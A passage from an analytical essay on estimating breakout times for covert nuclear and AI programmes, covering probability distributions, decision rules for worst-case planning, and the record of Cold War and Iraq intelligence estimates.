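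For a state that has centrifuges, breakout time comes from the division already described, with work measured in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, calculated that 9,000 of Iran's first-generation machines, each doing 1 SWU a year, would need six to seven months to produce material for one bomb from natural uranium. He put their actual average at 0.75 to 1 SWU, and at 0.75 the time rises to eight to nine months. Analysts have argued over this input. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* recounts that the group received a stream of emails, some of them rude, after publishing a calculation about Iran's Fordow plant, and had to defend its figure for the machines' actual performance.

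The starting material affects breakout time far more than the centrifuges' efficiency does. Iran Watch estimates that a hypothetical secret site with 3,132 centrifuges would need at least 496 days to enrich enough uranium for five weapons if it started from natural uranium, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5 percent, and 15 days from uranium enriched to 60 percent. (None of these includes the time to build the site.) An analyst who doesn't know which material a secret site would receive should use a distribution with three peaks, each weighted by the probability of that starting material, rather than a single smooth curve around 153 days. Similarly, if a rival AI project may have stolen a strong model's weights, the distribution of its breakout time should have separate peaks for the cases with and without the theft.

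Published estimates of Iran's breakout time usually give a range without the probability that the true figure falls inside it. The Forward's news report *Study* cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security of two to four months at the Natanz plant and at least 21 months at the smaller Fordow plant. In October 2015, the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gave a theoretical figure of under two months for Iran's whole programme, a little below the White House's estimate of two to three months.

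Readers can also easily mistake which part of the distribution a published figure represents. The Institute for Science and International Security worked with engineers at the University of Virginia to simulate how Iran could adapt the centrifuge arrangements it actually had, since a calculation for an ideal arrangement can mislead. The Institute's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* warns that the resulting figure is not a best or average estimate. A later note, *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, describes the results of the Institute's calculator as "credible, worst-case" times. A reader who takes such a figure for the median will think the danger is greater than the Institute's analysis implies.

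### When inputs move together, and when the model is wrong

In the invented example, the three inputs varied independently, so their errors often cancelled. An analyst who set every input to its one-in-twenty worst value would get a breakout time of 2.9 months. If the inputs are independent, the rival has only about a 1-in-300 chance of breaking out that fast.

The three inputs may not be independent. A state that has hidden more chips than outsiders think may also be better at recruiting staff and stealing methods, and an intelligence service that underestimates one part of a programme may underestimate the rest for the same reason. If all three inputs were perfectly correlated, the rival would have a 5 percent chance of finishing in under 2.9 months, and the chance of being too late would be 32 percent. The inputs can also be negatively correlated, if a state that is short of chips works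 harder on its methods. The true spread would then be narrower than in the simulation, which treats the inputs as independent.

In its smuggling model, Epoch AI divided 2025 into periods before, during and after the American ban on one chip. Separate random draws for each period would have partly cancelled out, making 2025 look more certain than 2024 for no good reason. Epoch AI therefore added a random shock common to all three periods, just large enough to give 2025 the same log-scale spread as 2024.

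The extremes also need not follow the bell curve. A fat-tailed distribution gives more weight to extreme values. For example, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, applied to the logarithm of breakout time, can have the same median as the original example and the same one chance in twenty of under 5 months. But it gives the rival one chance in a hundred of finishing within 2.2 months, compared with 3.5 months under the log-normal. The chance of finishing in under 8 months falls to 18 percent, so a government that looked only at that figure would miss the greater risk of a very early breakout.

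Analysts can't assign ranges to unknown unknowns, the possibilities they haven't thought of. The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for the model being wrong and guess what would follow. For example, an analyst might assign a one-in-ten chance that the rival has something outside the model, such as a stolen system or an unpublished method, that would cut its median breakout time to 4 months.

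| Version of the example | Median (months) | Chance of breakout in under 8 months | First percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 22% | 3.5 |
| Half the spread | 12 | 6% | 6.5 |
| Inputs in lockstep | 12 | 32% | 1.6 |
| Fat tail | 12 | 18% | 2.2 |
| One chance in ten of a hidden shortcut | 11 | 29% | 2.0 |

Apart from the version with half the spread, the chance of being too late runs from 18 to 32 percent, which is a tolerable amount of disagreement for most decisions. The first percentile varies by more than a factor of two, and it depends almost entirely on assumptions about the tail that no data on breakouts can check. Physical limits help a little, since a rival that still has to build a site can't finish before the site is ready, however the curve behaves. (Which point of the range a government should plan on is a matter for the next section.)

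### Whether the rival is trying

None of these figures measures intent, so an analyst needs separate probabilities for how fast a rival could go and whether it is trying. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival will attempt a breakout this year, and a 22 percent chance that an attempt would beat the response, the chance of a successful breakout is about 4 percent.

Evidence about trying comes largely from searching. Bayes' rule shows how much a search that finds nothing should reassure anyone. Imagine 100 rivals just like this one, 20 of which have a covert project. If a year's search would find 80 percent of such projects, it finds 16. That leaves 84 rivals with a clean record, four of them with a project, so the chance that a rival with a clean record is cheating falls from 20 percent to just under 5. If the search would find only 20 percent of projects, it finds four. Of the 96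 rivals with a clean record, 16 are cheating, and the chance falls only to about 17 percent. In general, if p is the chance of a project before the search and d is the chance that the search would find one, the chance afterwards is:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

When d is small, a clean record is what the searchers would expect whether or not there is a project, so it tells them little. (The formula ignores false alarms, which a weak search may also produce.)

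Repeating a weak search helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If each year's search has an independent 20 percent chance of finding an existing covert project, five years of finding nothing lower the probability that the rival has one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Suppose instead that current methods can't detect half of all covert projects and have a 40 percent chance each year of finding any of the others. The probability after the first year is the same, but after five years it is still about 12 percent. A new search method would then be more useful than another year with the old one. The rival may also start a project later. If a rival without one has a 5 percent chance of starting at the beginning of each year, a year of finding nothing with a 20 percent chance of detection leaves the probability at about 20 percent.

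A year of searching that finds nothing makes a covert project less likely. But a project that escaped detection would have had that year to work, and if the median breakout time is 12 months, there is an even chance that it has already finished.

Detection rates also affect the timing condition, because the eight months in the example are based on the assumption that inspectors will eventually find the project. With the earlier response window of nine months, a search that finds 80 percent of projects in a year would find the project in time in about 70 percent of cases, and one that finds 20 percent would do so in about 15 percent.

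The 20 percent starting point is invented, and nuclear history suggests a lower one. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model how advancing technology might help states hide weapons programmes. They start from about ten technically advanced states that could build a bomb and haven't, and give each a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. As a check, they count four clear secret efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, or about 0.11 a year. Without the two that began before 1991, the rate is 0.06. The count leaves out any programme that nobody found, so it is a lower limit, though probably close to the true number if detection has been as good as most specialists believe.

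Allison and Herzog also show that the two questions aren't independent. In their most extreme scenario, where AI rapidly makes concealment easier, they expect 0.40 undetected attempts in a decade if the rate of attempts stays constant, but 1.44 if the rate rises as states notice that they could avoid detection. A short breakout time may similarly tempt a state that would otherwise have complied. Analysts who multiply the two probabilities should therefore estimate how likely the rival is to try if it believes it could succeed. The rival's belief about its breakout time may differ from the analysts' estimate.

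### What the probabilities mean, and whether anyone can test them

Forecasters can base a 22 percent chance of rain on records of similar days, but analysts have no such record for covert AI projects. The rival also has only one breakout time, which it may not know itself. Most of the spread in the distribution therefore comes from the analyst's ignorance, which better information could reduce. Some comes from real chance, such as whether a training run fails. Risk analysts call these epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, and Allison and Herzog think that new technology mostly adds to the epistemic kind.

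This kind of probability is subjective because it measures how strongly a particular person believes something on particular evidence. It can still be judged good or bad. An analyst who gives the rival one chance in twenty of finishing within 5 months should regard 19 to 1 as fair odds for a bet on that outcome, and must not also give it one chance in ten of finishing within 4. Two analysts with the same evidence may reasonably disagree, but each should be able to identify the input they disagree about.

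Such judgements are usually tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events they give a 5 percent chance, about 5 percent happen. Testing this takes many cases. If analysts give an event a 5 percent chance when the true chance is 20 percent, there is a 41 percent chance that it does not happen in any of four cases and the mistake goes unnoticed. It takes around 20 cases to bring that below 2 percent, but Allison and Herzog list only four covert nuclear programmes since 1991.

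Breakout estimates are also hard to test, because they describe what would happen if a state tried to break out, and most states don't try. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War Digestif Part 1* (2025), an essay on the Iranian case, argues that such estimates can't really be right or wrong, since each describes one moment and events overtake it. Many failed to come true because diplomacy worked. That is a fair point about the headline number, but analysts can check many of the inputs. Before an inspection, they can write down how many chips they expect to find at a site and how sure they are, then compare this with what inspectors find. They can forecast how long a rival's next known data centre will take to build, or how good its next public model will be given the chips it probably used. A government could also hide chips in its own country and have its own analysts look for them,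 to measure the detection rate instead of guessing it.

These checks would reveal analysts whose ranges are habitually too narrow, a common fault. They would provide much less evidence about one-in-a-hundred cases, or about how a state behaves when it is determined to hide something.

### The case against numbers

Critics can object that a figure such as 22 percent looks like a measurement when it is a chain of guesses. Allison and Herzog concede that analysts lack the data to specify these distributions with confidence, so they present several scenarios instead of one forecast. Even careful modellers can be inconsistent: the upper bound of Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the share of smuggling that is detected is 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a footnote.

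People also quote breakout estimates without the assumptions behind them. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle notes that advocates used Iran's breakout timetables to argue for bombing its Fordow plant, and after the bombing used them to argue for diplomacy. Both times, they treated the timetable as a window about to close. A distribution would not stop this, because an advocate could quote the first percentile as easily as a worst-case date.

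But the alternative is usually a single date, which rests on the same guesses. Someone has still chosen the centrifuge performance, the starting material and the point in the range to report, and the reader can't see those choices. In a headline, a reader might mistake the Institute's worst-case figures for typical ones. Scenarios without probabilities leave readers to judge how likely each one is, and a busy minister will tend to treat one of them as certain.

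A rough model can also be better at comparing options than at predicting dates. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* makes this case for a deliberately crude model of Iranian enrichment, which it uses to compare packages of limits. An error that affects two packages equally has little effect on the comparison. A government could use a rough AI model in the same way to learn whether faster detection or a tighter cap on chips would do more for its safety, even if it didn't trust the 22 percent estimate. It should then report the estimate as "about one in five", alongside the results under the other assumptions, because the model isn't precise enough to justify a second decimal place.

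## When planning for the worst case is reasonable

A government that has a probability distribution for its rival's breakout time still has to decide which value to plan on. In the running example, the best estimate is 12 months, detection and response take eight months, and an attempted breakout has a 22 percent chance of finishing before the response does. The agreement looks safe if the government plans on 12 months, but useless if it plans on the one-in-twenty chance that breakout takes five months or less. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the government's rule for turning evidence into policy.

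### Seven rules and one set of facts

Worst-case planning picks the policy that would be best if the shortest plausible breakout time were certain. In practice it also assumes that the rival will cheat, since a short breakout time does harm only if the rival uses it. Best-estimate planning instead treats the median breakout time as certain. A government can also plan on a chosen percentile, which requires deciding in advance how unlikely a case it will prepare for. In the example, a government that plans on the 25th percentile (8.4 months) considers itself safe, but one that plans on the 20th (7.7 months) does not.

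Each of these methods replaces the whole distribution with one number. Other rules compare what could happen under each option. Suppose the government has three options, and measure losses on a scale where 100 is the harm done if a rival gains a decisive lead. The figures are invented:

| Option | Loss if the rival cheats and finishes before the response | Loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 0 |
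| Hedge (more monitoring, laboratories ready to restart) | 30 | 5 |
| Withdraw and resume development | 20 | 20 |

The hedge adds a fixed loss of 5 and prevents three-quarters of the harm. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival tries and a 22 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, the probability of the bad outcome is 4.4 percent. The expected loss is then 4.4 for carrying on, 6.1 for the hedge and 20 for withdrawing, so a government that minimises expected loss carries on. A worst-case planner considers only the losses in the first column, where the bad outcome happens, and withdraws. Withdrawing would minimise expected loss only if the bad outcome were more than 60 percent likely.

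Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it also favours withdrawing, because a worst loss of 20 is better than one of 30 or 100. But maximin differs from worst-case planning in a way that matters for treaties. If withdrawing from an agreement that the rival was keeping led to a war, at a loss of 120, maximin would reject withdrawal and choose the hedge. A worst-case planner would still withdraw, because worst-case planning ignores the column in which the rival complies.

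The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares options by their regret, meaning how much worse each one turns out than the best option would have been. If the rival cheats successfully, carrying on has a regret of 80, the hedge 10 and withdrawing 0. If it doesn't, the regrets are 0, 5 and 20. The rule chooses the hedge because its maximum regret, 10, is the smallest of the three.

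Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrated it in 1961 with two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the second holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains that, since red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler expressed this attitude as a formal rule. The decision maker holds a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected result under all of them, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

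Suppose the government thinks the chance of an attempt is between 10 and 40 percent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is between 18 and 32 percent. The bad outcome then has a probability between about 2 and 13 percent. At 13 percent, the expected loss is 13 if the government carries on, about 8 if it hedges and 20 if it withdraws, so the ambiguity-averse government hedges. This approach is cautious, but unlike worst-case planning it uses evidence. If better intelligence lowered the top of the range from 13 percent to 5, the government would carry on.

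### The argument and the hedging threshold

The argument for planning on the worst case has three premises. Being overtaken may be irreversible, because AI that helps to build its own successors could carry a rival further ahead every month. The loss would be far larger than the cost of preparing for it. And the probabilities are unreliable, so a government given an estimate of 1 percent can't rule out 5 percent. American intelligence officers reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union. The former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

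The first two premises lead to a simple rule. If a hedge costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has a probability p, it pays when:

p > C ÷ L

A hedge that would prevent the loss entirely and costs 1 percent of the loss is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. If the chance is 4.4 percent, the government should be willing to spend up to 4.4 percent of the loss. Most hedges only reduce the danger, so the fall in probability has to exceed C ÷ L for them to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, cutting detection and response time from 8 months to 5.3 would lower the chance of being too late from 22 percent to 6. With a 20 percent chance that the rival tries, the chance of disaster would fall from 4.4 percent to about 1.2, so the faster response is worth about 3.2 percent of the loss.

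Planners don't always need a precise probability to decide whether to hedge. Suppose the chance of the worst case is between 2 and 13 percent. A hedge that would prevent the entire loss is worth buying throughout that range if it costs 1 percent of the loss, and is never worth buying if it costs 20 percent. Planners need a better estimate only if the cost is between 2 and 13 percent of the loss. The argument therefore strongly supports cheap precautions, even when nobody agrees about the odds, but gives little support to expensive ones.

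The best-known rule that ignores this is the one percent doctrine. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who named it, US Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty when choosing its response. Under the threshold rule, a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe justifies spending up to 1 percent of the loss. Treating the danger as certain justifies spending a hundred times as much. The doctrine also gives no guidance when two dangers call for opposite responses. If a government sees a 1 percent chance that its rival is secretly breaking an AI agreement and a 1 percent chance that leaving the agreement would start a war, it can't treat both as certain.

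The Cold War offers some evidence against the premise that falling behind is irreversible. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads when he took office, and the Soviet Union about 300. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union passed the United States in the number of ICBMs (intercontinental ballistic missiles) in 1969, and in strategic missiles and bombers together in 1973, although it never caught up in warheads. The Soviet Union had been behind by twenty to one, but it closed most of the gap within two decades. AI may well be different, because a small nuclear force could deter an attack while its owner built more, and because AI research, unlike missile production, may speed itself up, as Gan's model assumes. The premise is more plausible for AI than it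 was for missiles, but it depends on that feedback being strong.

Some hedges are also irreversible. A government can cancel extra monitoring next year if the danger turns out to be small. If it resumes development and trains a dangerous model, it can't undo what its researchers have learned, and other countries may refuse to sign a second agreement with it. Intelligence about a rival usually improves with time, so a reversible hedge is worth more than an irreversible one of equal cost.

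### "Plausible" has no floor

The classic statement of worst-case planning is *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech McNamara (1967) gave in San Francisco. He said that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He wanted to ensure that enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the Soviet Union in return. That gave him a fixed requirement, which he put at 400 one-megaton warheads, enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. The United States then had more than 2,200 warheads on alert.

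The word "plausible" doesn't set a limit, and neither do other formulations. The Pentagon's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* measures forces against the worst conditions that planners can "reasonably" postulate. RAND's lecture outline *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* notes that "worst possible" is hard to define. The curve of possible breakout times has no natural cutoff either, so a cautious official can always choose a shorter time and can't be shown to be wrong.

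Caution also accumulates as an estimate passes from one office to another. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) recounts that in December 1962 McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces, double it, and buy that. Similarly, an intelligence service might report a breakout time of five months without saying that it sees only a one-in-twenty chance of breakout that soon. If a minister then halves the figure for safety, the government is planning for breakout within 2.5 months, which has a probability of about one in 600 under the service's own distribution, even though nobody decided to be that cautious.

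The same thing can happen inside a single estimate. Suppose the number of a rival's hidden chips is uncertain by a factor of 5.5, about as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips, and the efficiency of its methods is uncertain by a factor of 3. Both are 90 percent ranges, and the two quantities are independent and log-normal, as described earlier. An analyst who multiplies the two low ends together and the two high ends together gets a range spanning a factor of 5.5 × 3 = 16.5.

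That range is much too wide, because the two quantities will rarely both be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent, the squares of their spreads add on a log scale, so the combined factor is e raised to the power √((ln 5.5)² + (ln 3)²), or about 7.6. Setting both quantities to their one-in-twenty values therefore gives a case with a probability of about one in ninety. If the best estimate of breakout time is 12 months and nothing else is uncertain, the stacked assumptions give 3 months, while the true one-in-twenty time is 4.4 months. The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs, and with five equally uncertain inputs, each at its one-in-twenty value, the combined case has a probability of about one in 8,500.

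Stacking is legitimate if the inputs move together. An analyst who stacks them should say so, and explain why.

American analysts of Soviet forces made this mistake for years. Garthoff reports that by 1982, CIA analysts had noticed that the yearly estimates of future Soviet strategic forces kept coming out too high. The forecast for each weapon was reasonable on its own, but the Soviet Union could have bought the combined force only with a huge and unlikely increase in spending. Even the "low" versions were too high. The analysts couldn't tell which programmes Moscow would cut, so by 1986 they had devised a method that ran thousands of Monte Carlo simulations for each weapon to bring the total down to a more likely level. They proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate, but the other agencies' joint document went out without it, and the overestimates continued.

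### Forecasts and later counts

The Cold War offers the longest record of estimates about a secretive rival that analysts can now check. Garthoff's account, which draws on declassified National Intelligence Estimates (the joint judgements of the American agencies), includes these:

| Soviet force | American forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (made 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers |
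| ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | Up to 500 (December 1957) | 4 |
| ICBM launchers by mid-1965 | Up to 1,150 (US Air Force, June 1961) | 209 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 (1960) | 709 |
| ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | 400 to 700 (October 1964) | 1,371 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 (Team B, 1976) | 235 |

A supposed Soviet lead in heavy bombers, known as the "bomber gap," alarmed Congress and the public in the mid-1950s. Analysts had little information about Soviet aircraft production, so they relied on assumptions about what Moscow would want. By 1958, photographs of the factories from U-2 spy planes had helped to show that the gap was exaggerated.

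The "missile gap" followed at once, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched the first satellite in 1957 and American agencies forecast a rapid missile build-up. They had no good evidence about production and thought it more prudent to assume the worst than to be optimistic. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces one forecast, of 500 new missiles a year, to the assumption that Soviet industry could do what American industry could. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A rival that wants to look strong can exploit worst-case planning with little effort until someone checks its claims.

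Many people who used the forecasts also didn't realise that they described a worst case. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and politicians compared this with the number the United States planned to deploy. The Pentagon began giving Congress a probable figure only in January 1960. By the end of that year, the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs. Satellite photographs resolved the uncertainty in 1961, and McNamara recalls finding within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap was in America's favour.

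But several estimates were too low. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, before the earliest date the agency had thought possible. A government planning for the CIA's worst case would still have been surprised. The CIA's estimate is the closest parallel in the record to an estimate of breakout time.

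The forecasts of medium-range missiles were too low for a different reason. These missiles threatened Europe and Asia, and Garthoff thinks American analysts were too preoccupied with attacks on the United States to see why Moscow would want so many. The analysts underestimated ICBMs from 1963 to 1968 because they assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred. Even the US Air Force, usually the most pessimistic of the agencies, forecast at most 900 for 1970, when the count was 1,371. In September 1962 the agencies unanimously concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed and was right. U-2 flights, a small precaution against the forecast being wrong, found the missiles before the Soviet Union could finish installing them.

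Garthoff concludes that American agencies overstated the Soviet threat for most of the Cold War, with the notable exception of the late-1960s ICBM forecasts. He also finds that from the early 1960s their counts of existing forces were generally accurate, and that the errors came in forecasts of future ones. An AI breakout time is a forecast, and it would depend on a count of hidden chips, which would be much less reliable than a satellite count of missile silos. The record gives good reason to expect large errors, and some reason to expect them to overstate the threat. But no single correction works every time, since an analyst who halved every forecast because of the missile gap would have done worse in 1964 than one who made no adjustment.

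A hedge should be judged by what people could have known when they paid for it, so a forecast that proves too high doesn't by itself show that the hedge was a mistake. In 1957 people knew very little. By 1960 there was a better case for lower figures, and Army and Navy intelligence were already making it.

### What the rival does in reply

The threshold rule treats the probability of loss as fixed, like the chance of a storm. Garthoff's main complaint about worst-case estimating in the Cold War is that it did the same. Analysts almost never recognised that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones, or that their own estimates, by shaping American policy, could affect the threat they were estimating. In the same 1967 speech in which he recommended planning for the worst plausible case, McNamara said that a build-up on one side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other.

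In the mid-1960s the Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would build a nationwide missile defence and put several warheads, each with its own target, on every large missile. McNamara told President Johnson in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that there was no evidence yet of Soviet work on such warheads, and that the United States might not see any until about three years before deployment. With so little warning, it made sense to hedge by shortening America's response time, and the Pentagon accelerated a new submarine missile and an ICBM that would each carry several warheads. The Soviet Union never built the nationwide defence, and a 1974 agreement limited it to 100 interceptor launchers around Moscow. The United States began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. The Soviet Union followed in 1975 and was soon adding 1,000 warheads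 a year, which helped to persuade many Americans that their own missiles had become vulnerable.

Whether the Soviet Union would have done this anyway is disputed. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, said of American restraint that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up." The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the action-reaction theory goes largely unchallenged only because few people know the history. Both objections have some force, since the Soviet Union kept building ICBMs after the United States stopped adding to its own in 1967, although by then the United States was working on multiple warheads instead. A rival doesn't always respond to a hedge, but a planner still needs to estimate how much it might.

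The threshold rule can take this into account. Suppose that the rival feels threatened when the government cuts its detection and response time to 5.3 months, and becomes more likely to cheat. The chance of an attempt would have to rise from 20 percent to more than 70 before the government was worse off, leaving aside what the hedge costs. Faster detection might even make cheating less tempting. Resuming development has no such margin of safety, because it gives the rival a reason to race and leaves it no agreement to break. (A later section explains how a purely defensive hedge can look like preparation for an attack.)

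### Evidence that can't change the plan

Worst-case planning considers only the worst outcome, so evidence affects it only by ruling that outcome out, not by making it less likely. The planner may also start to read reassuring evidence as alarming. During the missile gap, the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly took this as a sign of technical trouble, but the US Air Force thought it meant that the missile worked and deployment had begun.

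Team B, a panel of outside critics, went further. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, invited them in 1976 to study the same secret data as the official estimators and reach their own conclusions. They judged that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Garthoff finds that virtually all of their criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that their errors on several specific points all overstated the danger. They also thought it ominous that American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet programme to detect submarines without using sound. Someone who reasoned that way would have been alarmed whether or not intelligence found such a programme.

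Steven Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, defended the exercise in a discussion of Garthoff's paper. He accepted that some of its projections were wrong but thought it had made analysts take seriously the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war differently from Americans. That is a good argument for having an official pessimist, but not for basing policy on the pessimist's figures. The extent of the panel's influence is unclear. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the estimates was small, while *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) holds that its conclusions influenced official judgements of Soviet intentions. Four years after the exercise, a critic in The New York Review of Books thought it had greatly affected American defence spending.

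Garthoff also notes that nobody in the American government directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. He thinks this was a decision for policymakers, but intelligence officers often made it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case. Officials who then added their own margin couldn't know that the estimate already contained one. An intelligence service can avoid this double counting by reporting the whole range and leaving ministers to choose the percentile and defend it.

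The choice of rule also affects what a rival can gain by being open. Suppose a state complying with an AI agreement lets inspectors examine its chip records, and this halves the spread of estimates of its breakout time without moving the median. In the running example, the other government's expected loss from carrying on then falls by nearly three-quarters, and if it plans on the one-in-twenty case, it can also plan for a longer breakout time. A worst-case planner with no stated floor can keep assuming three months, and if it does, the complying state gains nothing by being open.

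## Iraq: one underestimate, then one overestimate

Team B, a group of outsiders on a short assignment, found it ominous that nobody could see one suspected Soviet anti-submarine programme. Most American intelligence agencies later reasoned about Iraq in much the same way, though they had a better excuse because they had already missed a real nuclear programme there.

### The programme they missed

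On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq called the reactor purely scientific. Israel was convinced that it served a secret weapons programme, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Many people later credited the strike with ending Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good, but a 2004 paper by Dan Reiter of Emory University, cited by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, called that success a myth.

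Iraqi sources that became available later suggest the strike had mixed effects. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that it led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. The strike also removed what outsiders could most easily watch. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

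After the strike, Iraq concentrated on enriching uranium, and its largest effort used electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of the more common uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used this method for its first uranium bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, and Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared.

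In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter in the 2005 report of the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, the agencies thought this because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. They took the lack of evidence to mean that there was little to find.

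After the Gulf War of early 1991, UN inspectors photographed a convoy carrying calutron parts away from a site that they had asked to enter. Iraq then admitted to a large enrichment effort but still concealed much of its centrifuge work. Inspectors learned the full story only in 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. In August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to turn highly enriched fuel from its research reactors, which the IAEA was inspecting, into a single bomb by about April 1991. Allied bombing ended the work in January 1991.

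Iraq would probably have missed that date, because the fuel held barely enough material and the weapon's design was unfinished. Postwar estimates for a bomb made from uranium that Iraq had enriched itself ranged from about a year to three years or more. By 1990 Iraq had built only four centrifuges, so its more modern enrichment route was far from ready. Braut-Hegghammer judges overall that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency. On any of these accounts, the agencies' late-1990 estimate was several years too long. The shortest path also started from material whose existence and location everyone knew. A single date for "the Iraqi bomb" did not distinguish that path from the slower one, in which Iraq enriched its own uranium.

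### A clock with no start date

The discovery deeply affected how the agencies judged Iraq for the next decade. The Robb-Silberman commission traced their assessments year by year:

| Date | American judgement | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | No weapon until the late 1990s | No sign of a coordinated programme |
| September 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild in secret but hasn't started | Iraqi deception of inspectors |
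| October 1997 | Five to seven years to produce enough fissile material, starting date unknown | No firm evidence of rebuilding |
| December 2000 | No major steps towards rebuilding | Little new information since inspectors left in 1998 |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Aluminium tubes, other purchases, staff movements |

The analysts behind the 1997 assessment had a sound estimate of Iraq's breakout time but couldn't tell how close Iraq was to a bomb. They agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years from the start of a serious effort, assuming some foreign help, but they didn't know whether it had started one in the six years since the war. If Iraq had begun in 1991, it might already have had the fissile material for a bomb. If it hadn't begun, it would have none before late 2002. The uncertainty about the start date, at six years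 and growing, was larger than the two-year uncertainty about the project's length.

In March 2001, intelligence showed that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA soon concluded that they were most likely rotors for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre rockets. They still disagreed when the Senate asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint judgement, and gave the agencies three weeks to produce it instead of the usual months.

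### The estimate of October 2002

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) estimated that Iraq could make a weapon "within several months to a year" if it acquired fissile material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it didn't. In a "much less likely" case, Iraq could produce enough material for a weapon by 2005 to 2007. The agencies had learned from 1990 to separate the fast path from the slow one. However, they gave no probability that Iraq would obtain foreign material, so readers had no way to weigh a timeline of months against one of years. The 2007 to 2009 range also matches the old estimate of five to seven years, counted from 2002.

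King (2003), a Republican congressman, put the declassified text into the Congressional Record as *Key Judgments*, including its list of confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme and could build a weapon in months to a year once it had the material. They had only moderate confidence that it would have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. They also had high confidence that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs", a judgment about activity they hadn't seen.

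The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented. It agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to preserve the ability to build them. But it found no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme, and it refused to give a date for "activities it does not now see happening". INR also accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes.

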